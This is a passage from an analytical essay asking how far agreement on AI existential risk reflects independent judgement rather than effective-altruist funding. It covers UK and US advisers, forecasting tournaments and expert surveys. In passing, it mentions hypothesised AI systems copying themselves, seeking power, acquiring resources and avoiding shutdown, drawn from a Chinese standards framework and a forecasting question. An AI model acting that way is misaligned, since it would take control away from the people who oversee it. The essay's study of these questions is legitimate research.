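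Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which skilled forecasters put the risk from AI far below Ord's figure. Open Philanthropy probably would not have awarded this prize if it wanted only agreement. But the funders chose the topic, so entrants spent their time on AI rather than engineered viruses.

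### Student groups

Open Philanthropy began to prioritise existential risk from AI in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote that the subject then offered little status or money. By 2023, according to the Washington Post article in the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to work on it. A new fellowship paid each student leader up to $80,000 a year plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and gave groups up to $100,000 a year. In about eighteen months, AI safety groups, many led by students on this fellowship, appeared on some 20 American and European campuses.

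Somebody who took up the cause in 2016 had less to gain from it than a student leader in 2023, so their conviction is somewhat better evidence that the arguments persuaded them. The later students may well have been sincere too, since most applicants for such a fellowship are presumably worried already. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it funded work on these risks because others were neglecting them as speculative, and compared this with its work on pandemics before the coronavirus.

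Gabriel Mukobi, who helped to start Stanford's group in 2022, found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity when he first heard the idea, and at the time he was more concerned about farm animals. He joined the university's effective-altruism club, and by 2022 the progress of AI had made the warnings look prescient. Like Bengio, he heard the idea, doubted it, saw new evidence and then became concerned, but in his case this took only a couple of years.

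Mukobi's plans for the group also show how agreement can come from selection. He wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Those professors may have been the people on campus best able to find a flaw in the argument. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by mid-2023. Even if most of them came away worried, we would learn little about what a critical audience would conclude.

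His email inviting students to the first course mentioned human extinction but not effective altruism. A student who joined through it could truthfully say years later that, as far as they knew, the movement had not influenced their views. Another email, in spring 2023, said that "everyone" was starting to notice the consequences of AI, and linked each word to a different article, tweet or video. A reader could easily take each link as a separate confirmation.

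Stanford also allows a small comparison between two people with much the same exposure. In 2018 Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, designed a course for first-year students on preventing human extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and AI. Open Philanthropy later gave them more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk. Luby seems to have found the case for AI risk persuasive, and rearranged his lessons to emphasize the imminent dangers. Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat. He thought AI could not take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, because too many people would be in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. Because of ChatGPT, though, he came to think AI safety deserved some attention.

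The money therefore didn't buy Edwards's agreement, though it did help both men give the subject more attention. Shared funding matters more for deciding how many warnings are independent. Open Philanthropy supported the research initiative, its annual conference and a student group, so three warnings from Stanford might count as only one. They could still count as three if the people involved made up their own minds, as Edwards did.

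### Britain from March to November 2023

In eight months, the British government went from mentioning existential risk in a text box to hosting a world summit on the dangers of advanced AI.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | A white paper lists existential risk from AI among the risks that a central unit should monitor |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
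| Late May | Hundreds of scientists and company leaders sign the statement on extinction |
| June | Sunak announces the summit, and the investor Ian Hogarth becomes chair of an AI taskforce |
| 7 September | The taskforce names its advisers and partners |
| 26 October | Sunak gives a speech on the risks of AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley |

The UK government's white paper described existential risks from artificial general intelligence as "high impact but low probability". In an October speech, Sunak first discussed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Between the white paper and the speech, the government had set up a taskforce, hired researchers and organised a summit, but it still publicly described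 the worst outcome as unlikely.

This fits poorly with the simplest account of influence, in which new advisers with alarming estimates persuaded the prime minister that extinction was likely. But they could still have persuaded him to do more about a danger he considered unlikely.

The white paper appeared months before the taskforce named its advisers, but the movement could still have influenced its wording, because British researchers had been studying existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge for over a decade. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Rees and Tallinn helped to found, called the passage on existential risk encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, also sent in evidence. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* notes how much had happened in AI since March, including heightened concern about risks to society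 as a whole. Officials could have taken the passage from one of these groups, or added it because a list of risks would look incomplete without the worst case. Early drafts of the white paper would help show which.

Much of the rise in attention came in May and June, when several causes coincided. ChatGPT was about six months old. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, soon after the statement on extinction. Sunak had also just met the three company heads to discuss joint action on safety, which the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records.

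One of the company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, was an early effective altruist. The company heads also had commercial interests. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential" and, fifteen months later, was lobbying against a minor safety provision. If Altman's warnings impressed Sunak, the movement influenced him indirectly at most, but Altman's later lobbying makes those warnings weaker evidence of danger.

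### The taskforce's advisers

The taskforce started with £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) says that in June its parent department employed only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce had recruited people from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, among others.

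Only one of the first seven members of its advisory board, Paul Christiano, was clearly an effective altruist. Bengio had a looser tie through the 2017 grant to Mila. Three members worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The other two were Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was also helping to organise the summit, and a family doctor who had chaired her profession's college.

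The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, looked into these people's backgrounds for Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) and argued that private interests could unduly influence the group. It reported that Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. David Krueger, one of only two expert researchers the taskforce listed, had helped Mila get its grant and had received about $2.3 million from effective-altruist bodies. The department didn't respond to The Citizens' questions.

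The same article also describes ties to the AI industry. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company. Google had given Mila successive grants of $4.5 million, $4 million and $1.5 million, a total of $10 million, which is about four times what Open Philanthropy gave. If grants showed who had shaped Bengio's opinions, Google would be the stronger candidate, but nobody thinks Google persuaded him to worry about extinction.

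Staff on loan were probably a more direct route into the department than the board. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that left Oxford University in 2021. According to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, it wrote several memos for British policymakers and seconded people to the technology department. GovAI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, and its legal host was Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective-altruist projects.

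GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, had warned the movement against deferring to Yudkowsky. A civil servant who learned about AI from GovAI's staff would not necessarily have heard the movement's most frightening numbers. GovAI has a reason to make its influence sound large, because annual reports are partly for donors. Even so, in its report GovAI describes policymakers as waking up to AI "quite abruptly", at a moment it had spent years preparing for. On this account, events created the demand for advice, and the movement had people ready to supply it.

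That makes the advisers' ties hard to interpret. Suppose that four in five AI safety specialists in 2023 had some link to the movement. A government that became worried only because of ChatGPT, and then hired three specialists at random, would have a 99% chance of hiring at least one with a link. Such a link is therefore almost no evidence of why the government became worried.

The links could still matter for what happened next, because ministers chose some advisers and dropped others. The terms of the AI Council, an older advisory group, ended soon after the taskforce began, as the UK government announced. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that ministers also dismissed eight experts who were due to scrutinise how public bodies use algorithms. A government that replaces specialists in present harms with specialists in future harms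 will hear more about future harms. But ministers made that choice, which suggests they were interested in future harms before most of the new advisers arrived.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists where they worked. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young), and each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

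A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Open Philanthropy's initial funding for Horizon at $2.9 million. By comparison, Lazzaro notes that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. But a fellow who works in a senator's office may affect its decisions more than a lobbyist who visits, so the sums aren't a good guide to influence.

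In May 2024, Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a joint plan for AI policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observes that the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation but also has a section on safeguarding against AI risks, which he takes as a sign of the safety community's influence. Three of the four senators had funded fellows working for them a few months earlier, so conditions for influence were about as favourable as they could be, yet the plan drew attention for innovation rather than safety. The section on risks may be the fellows' work, but a Senate plan for a new technology would probably have included one anyway.

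Politico's reporting also focused on RAND, a research organisation, which it found had heavily shaped President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* repeats this finding. The order led to an American AI Safety Institute, where Christiano took a post. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had longstanding ties to effective altruism and until the end of 2023 belonged to the trust that helps govern Anthropic, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico that the movement's funders had achieved "an epic infiltration" of policy circles.

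Some people in those circles disagree. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, and invited anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda at RAND, because "it is not set up to do that". He had already criticised the movement in public, so RAND evidently tolerates dissent. RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks did not name AI as the largest, which would be surprising if the movement had captured RAND.

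Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, made the stronger claim that American officials had been tracking AI risks independently, long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". His company took no philanthropic money, which makes him a useful witness, but it sells AI training and testing to government. His claim is plausible for dangers that a defence department would study anyway, such as unreliable weapons. It doesn't show that officials had thought about human extinction before someone else raised it with them.

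Some links run through several organisations. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* describes an institute for AI policy funded by Rethink Priorities, an effective-altruist think tank. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy. A senator who heard from the institute, a RAND researcher and a Horizon fellow might think three organisations had each reached the same view. But Semafor also found a new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder said he was paying for it himself.

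By November 2025 the movement's opponents held power, and David Sacks, the investor who advised President Trump on AI, was attacking Open Philanthropy for funding alarm about the technology. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI poses some unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Open Philanthropy had paid for staff in politicians' offices and was now citing agreement among politicians as support for its position. The agreement may be real and well founded, but no one is in a weaker position than the funder to cite it as confirmation.

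### China and the meaning of "safety"

China is a better test of whether a government can become concerned about AI without the movement's people, because American foundations don't pay for staff in Chinese ministries. The Chinese government still signed the Bletchley Declaration, two weeks after publishing its own *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which calls for AI to stay under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee went further. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists the risk that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control.

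So a government can take loss of control seriously without having the movement's fellows in its offices. But the committee's list closely resembles Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about why machines would seek power. By 2024 that argument was in books, international reports and the speeches of famous scientists, so Chinese officials could have picked it up without meeting an effective altruist. Papers that Chinese scientists wrote before ChatGPT would be a better test. If those scientists reached the same conclusion without citing Bostrom, or through a different argument, that would be some evidence of independent discovery. Neither official text ranks AI above nuclear war or pandemics.

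Governments may also mean different things when they agree about "safety". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appear close together. They slid a window of 15 words along each text and counted how often two words fell inside it at the same time. Their score for a pair of words x and y is:

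ln[P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −ln P(x and y)

P is the share of windows that contain the word or words. The score is 0 if the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

| Texts | Word most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 0.52 | 975 |
| United States | robustness | 0.38 | 15 |
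| China | stability | 0.24 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things when they regulate AI. The European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as part of how social order is maintained. They argue that the rules differ so much for this reason, rather than because of rivalry or poor coordination.

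The counts support this unevenly. If the window moves along one word at a time, each use of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and the second-ranked American word, "reliability", each appear in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so each was probably used only once. The description of American policy as engineering therefore seems to depend on one or two sentences. "Health" would have appeared at least 65 times in the European texts, which is much firmer evidence, and "stability" about nine times in the Chinese texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it would probably appear near words about public order even if Chinese officials thought about AI just as Europeans do.

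Still, Guo and Zhang list the twenty words most closely tied to "safety" in each of the three sets of texts, and none of the sixty refers to extinction or to losing control of AI. There is official concern about those outcomes, but most of what these governments write about AI safety is about other subjects. China, the European Union and the United States all signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley, but they agreed on less than their shared use of the word "safety" suggests.

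### From Vance in Paris to Trump's guardrails

In February 2025 JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The AI Now Institute, which thinks concern about existential risk distracted governments from present harms, describes how quickly the apparent 2023 consensus on guardrails disappeared.

If officials' concern fades when the movement's contacts leave, that normally suggests the officials had adopted it on trust. An election makes this test much less useful because it replaces the officials along with their advisers. Biden's staff may have stayed just as worried after leaving office. There is no sign that AI had become less dangerous by February 2025, so the election result is a better explanation for the change in policy. This is also a reason for caution about the earlier agreement, because a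 government can reverse its position without anyone in it reweighing the evidence.

President Trump partly reversed his position on AI risk in autumn 2026. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026).

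Effective altruists on the White House staff are an unlikely explanation for Trump's softer line, given how Sacks had spoken about their funders. New evidence is a better explanation, since OpenAI was disclosing one incident after another that autumn and well-known researchers were warning in public that AI could kill everyone. But the midterm elections were in early November, and a politician might soften an unpopular line without becoming more worried. Trump had already called the argument a hoax, so he had heard it before and isn't an example of someone who reached it independently.

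The shift was small in any case. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). He accepts that AI carries risks worth managing, which is well short of ranking it above every other danger. He accepts guardrails only if the United States keeps its place in the race with China.

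## Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

Jobs and grants show who had a chance to hear the case for AI risk, but not how they judged it. To find out whether outsiders assess the arguments, a few researchers have recorded people's views before and after presenting the case to them.

### Four months of debate in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Eighty were experts, including 32 on AI and smaller groups on biological, nuclear and climate risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a couple of years. Over four stages, participants gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward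 accuracy, so they offered prizes for persuasive reasoning and for guessing what other participants would forecast.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. Experts were more pessimistic about all three dangers. The median AI expert gave AI 3%, and the median nuclear expert gave nuclear war 0.55%.

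The superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction, as effective altruists do, but gave it about a twenty-sixth of Ord's 10%. Dividing every number in Ord's table by 26 would leave AI at the top, but the superforecasters' estimates don't all differ from his by the same factor. Their figure for nuclear war is close to his 0.1%, while their figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times lower than his, so they disagree with him about which danger comes second. Ord was also estimating a broader kind of catastrophe than extinction, which explains some of the difference between their numbers.

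I think the superforecasters' ranking is the best evidence that people outside the movement share its ranking. Only about 9% of the superforecasters had ever attended an effective-altruist meetup, and they estimated several risks, not just AI. But the organisers' background material listed earlier estimates of the risk from AI, including Ord's 1 in 10, so the superforecasters didn't reach their ranking in isolation. The ranking also changes for lesser disasters. They gave nuclear war the highest chance, 4%, of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and gave AI 2.13%.

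The experts' figures are weaker evidence of how the risks rank, because the figure for AI came from AI experts and the figure for nuclear war came from nuclear experts. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective-altruist meetup, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk. Their greater concern about AI could come from the movement, from knowing more, or from worried people choosing this work. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

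The superforecasters gave AI risk low probabilities but still treated it as a priority. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked at the end how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war. They apparently favoured AI for extra money because they thought it was neglected.

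Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. But superforecasters who dismissed the danger were equally safe from embarrassment, so this explanation doesn't show which side was right.

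The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly heard the arguments. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who found the discussion spread too thinly over 59 questions, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and couldn't get the sceptics to look closely at recent progress. After seeing the results, Alexander still lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, from 33% to 20–25%. He found the arguments McCluskey reported unimpressive and changed his estimate partly out of respect for the participants' record, so trust can also make people less worried about AI.

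Doubts about whether AI would become powerful don't fully explain the low figures either. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1%.

### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time they did so in July 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared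 with 24.6% for experts.

That counts against the superforecasters' picture of AI, but less than four independent surprises would, because the same rapid improvement in language models was behind all four. The two groups were about equally accurate over the full set of 38 questions. Correlations between individuals' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, so the record so far gives no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38% or the reverse. A harder test will come in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

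### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

If the tournament had failed because people didn't engage with each other, more time and a narrower subject should have helped. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to test this in April and May 2023. The researchers invited 11 sceptics who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They also sought 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%, first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then more widely among AI safety researchers and organisations such as Rethink Priorities.

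The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them joined question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both tried to summarise the other's view. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked for 31.

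| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
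| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small shift from 25% to 20% owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

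In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours each would have brought agreement.

The two sides still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also weighed evidence differently. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived.

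The sceptics' median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to about 1% if independent evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, according to Karger. They gave that finding about a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer to this question, one of the most useful they found, would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. Some of this is arithmetic, because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1% (10% of 1% is already 0.1%).

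A change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative events for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take it as a sign of surprising new information. That is a sensible reason to listen to peers, but it makes participants' opinions less independent.

The sceptics had heard the case at length and could explain it, so their rejection of it is much better evidence than the silence of people who were never asked. But the organisers had picked people who still put the risk below 1% after the tournament, which excluded anyone convinced by those months of discussion. The project therefore shows that capable people can understand the arguments and reject them, but not how many newcomers would.

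### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety, and about 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for the power-seeking argument.

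The respondents least familiar with the research were also the least concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

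Hearing the arguments may change some people's minds, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation could come from AI safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and mostly came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew their own field's terms and were far less likely than other experts to call the risks overstated, so including them could produce a negative correlation even if learning the terms had changed no one's mind.

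A survey at Harvard in March 2026 found almost the opposite pattern. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After the talk, Greg Kestin, a physicist, put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

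About 180 people came, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
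| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, familiarity had no significant link with concern. Afterwards, people with more familiarity tended to be less concerned, with a correlation of −0.25, about as strong as Field's result but in the opposite direction. The simplest explanation is that the talk was new to some people but not to others. Two of the ten experts became less concerned, which is too few to suggest that expertise reduces concern.

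The talk probably did move people, but this is weak evidence of why. After listening to one good speaker for an hour, a newcomer may have assessed the argument or may simply have been impressed. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after the talk, even anonymously. No comparison group heard a talk arguing the other side, which might have moved newcomers just as far in the opposite direction. Soares also gave the talk himself and was one of the two people who reported its effect.

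### Why these audiences can't stand in for researchers in general

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who find the book's claim ridiculous mostly didn't come. Before Soares spoke, the audience's average estimate was already about three times the 16.2% average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

A talk on AI risk may affect the people who choose to attend very differently from how it would affect everyone else. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers would attend, and that the talk would make 12 of them more worried, but only 4 of the other 80 if they had to listen. A survey of attendees would find that the talk moved 60% of them, when the figure for all 100 researchers would be 16%. Such a survey could also understate the overall effect, if those who attend are already so worried that they can't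 become much more so.

Field's survey has a similar problem at an earlier stage. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and people who care about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Even a perfect sample wouldn't show whether people started worrying about AI before or after they read about its risks. Field divided the results by profession, but that doesn't settle either point, because the academics in the sample also chose to reply.

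Field's survey does contain a randomised test, which comes closer. Each participant read one of four passages, picked by chance:

- Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI.
- Bill Joy's essay from 2000.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid progress in the near future.
- A WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither general intelligence nor extinction, as a baseline.

Field found a slight rise in concern but no significant effect from any passage. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short excerpt may also be too little to change an expert's mind.

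The written answers show more clearly that some participants assessed what they read. One objected that nobody can infer the future by extending a line on a graph, because by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest possible length. This participant was responding to a particular fault in the argument, not just to the writer's reputation.

Field drew the survey's statements from interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, who in 2022 presented around 100 AI researchers with standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Interviews like these record people's objections and can show whether a reply satisfies the person who objected. Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. They may find it better argued, or they may trust its writers more.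 Interviews can't show which, because the two kinds of material differ in both their writers and their arguments.

### Who looks for the objections?

People can carefully assess every argument they hear and still be misled if they heard a lopsided selection. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this worry about confident predictions of doom. Sempere thinks AI could well be dangerous and puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%, but considers an estimate of 80% a sign that something has gone wrong.

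Sempere objects that a small, clever community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has spent as long looking for arguments that it isn't, because researchers who think the idea is nonsense go back to other work. A colleague in his forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics, where believers write far more than sceptics do and so have an answer ready for every common objection. Believers would therefore feel they were winning the argument whether or not God existed.

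The imbalance also affects conversations. Newcomers each raise a different objection, and an advocate who has heard it many times answers it well. Each newcomer is persuaded, even though their objections taken together might have outweighed the advocate's case.

Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and the worried side has found nine while the sceptics have found three. A fair-minded outsider who reads everything available will see nine arguments for worry and three against, and will become worried even though the question is evenly balanced. If a thousand outsiders do the same, their agreement reflects how much effort each side put into finding arguments.

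One reader replied that the imbalance matters less in an old debate. Ten times the effort is a big advantage when people are looking for the tenth argument, but a small one by the thousandth, when few remain to be found. In the example, the sceptics would by now have found eight or nine of their considerations, and the outsider would see a nearly fair picture. The same reader thought that plenty of people had argued against AI risk, though with less care, and that effective altruists look harder for flaws in their own case than apologists do.

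How far this answers Sempere depends on whether the search for arguments is nearly over. Arguments about systems that don't exist yet may keep changing as the technology does, and Sempere notes that many of the original ones were about very different kinds of AI from today's language models. The 2023 project partly corrected the imbalance by paying sceptics to work on the question, though 80 hours each is still very little compared with a career. Their case was strong enough that none of the concerned participants became more worried.

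Sempere also took it as a sign of social pressure that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives. The reader replied that the rest of society exerts stronger pressure in the other direction, because the idea sounds like science fiction, and that some people can think about it properly only among others who take it seriously. The increase in worry after moving is consistent with both explanations.

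In another reply, an 80,000 Hours employee said they already allowed for such problems. They found the arguments persuasive, deferred in part to people who knew more and were more worried, and then lowered the resulting estimate to about 5%. The 5% is therefore not an independent judgement. The employee admitted that discounting estimates this way could also tempt the most worried people to give higher numbers, knowing that others will discount them.

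### An experiment

To tell whether people are judging an argument or trusting its source, researchers would have to vary the argument and the name attached to it separately. They could randomly sample AI researchers who publish at major conferences, describe the study only as about new technology, and pay enough that most of those invited accept. Participants would estimate the probabilities of catastrophes from AI, pandemics and nuclear war before reading anything, so that the study could detect changes in how they rank the risks as well as in their general alarm.

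Each person would then receive a randomly chosen version. One group would read a careful case that AI is the largest of the three risks. Another would read a case with a serious flaw, such as concluding that AI is the largest risk after giving a probability for AI but not for the other two. Half of each group would learn, with the scientist's permission, that a scientist they respect endorses the argument, and half would see no name. A third group would read only the scientist's conclusion, with no argument, and a fourth would read about something unrelated.

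| What participants receive | If they adopt views on the merits | If they adopt views on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument, no name | Many move | Few move |
| Sound argument, respected name | Many move | Many move |
| Flawed argument, no name | Few move | Few move |
| Flawed argument, respected name | Few move | Many move |
| Respected name and conclusion only | Few move | Many move |

Most people would probably respond to both the quality of the argument and the name attached to it, and the results would show how much each mattered. Agreement with the sound version would be informative if that version moved 30% of readers and the flawed one moved 10%, but almost uninformative if the figures were 30% and 28%. If readers responded strongly to the name, observers shouldn't count their agreement as an independent judgment.

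The researchers could meet Sempere's objection by also giving half of the participants the best available case against the ranking, written by sceptics paid to spend months on it. Everyone would answer again in private some months later, because the effect of a persuasive text can fade. The researchers would then have to tell those who read the flawed version what was wrong with it.

The study would need about 290 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% of readers changing their views. With 145 people for each of the four main versions, it could use the same 580 people to compare sound with flawed arguments and named with unnamed ones. This sample size is manageable, since AI Impacts got answers from nearly five times as many people in 2023.

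Finding people who haven't already made up their minds would be harder. A third of Field's respondents knew at most the name of the alignment problem, so there may still be enough, but researchers starting a study in 2027 will find fewer than they would have in 2015.
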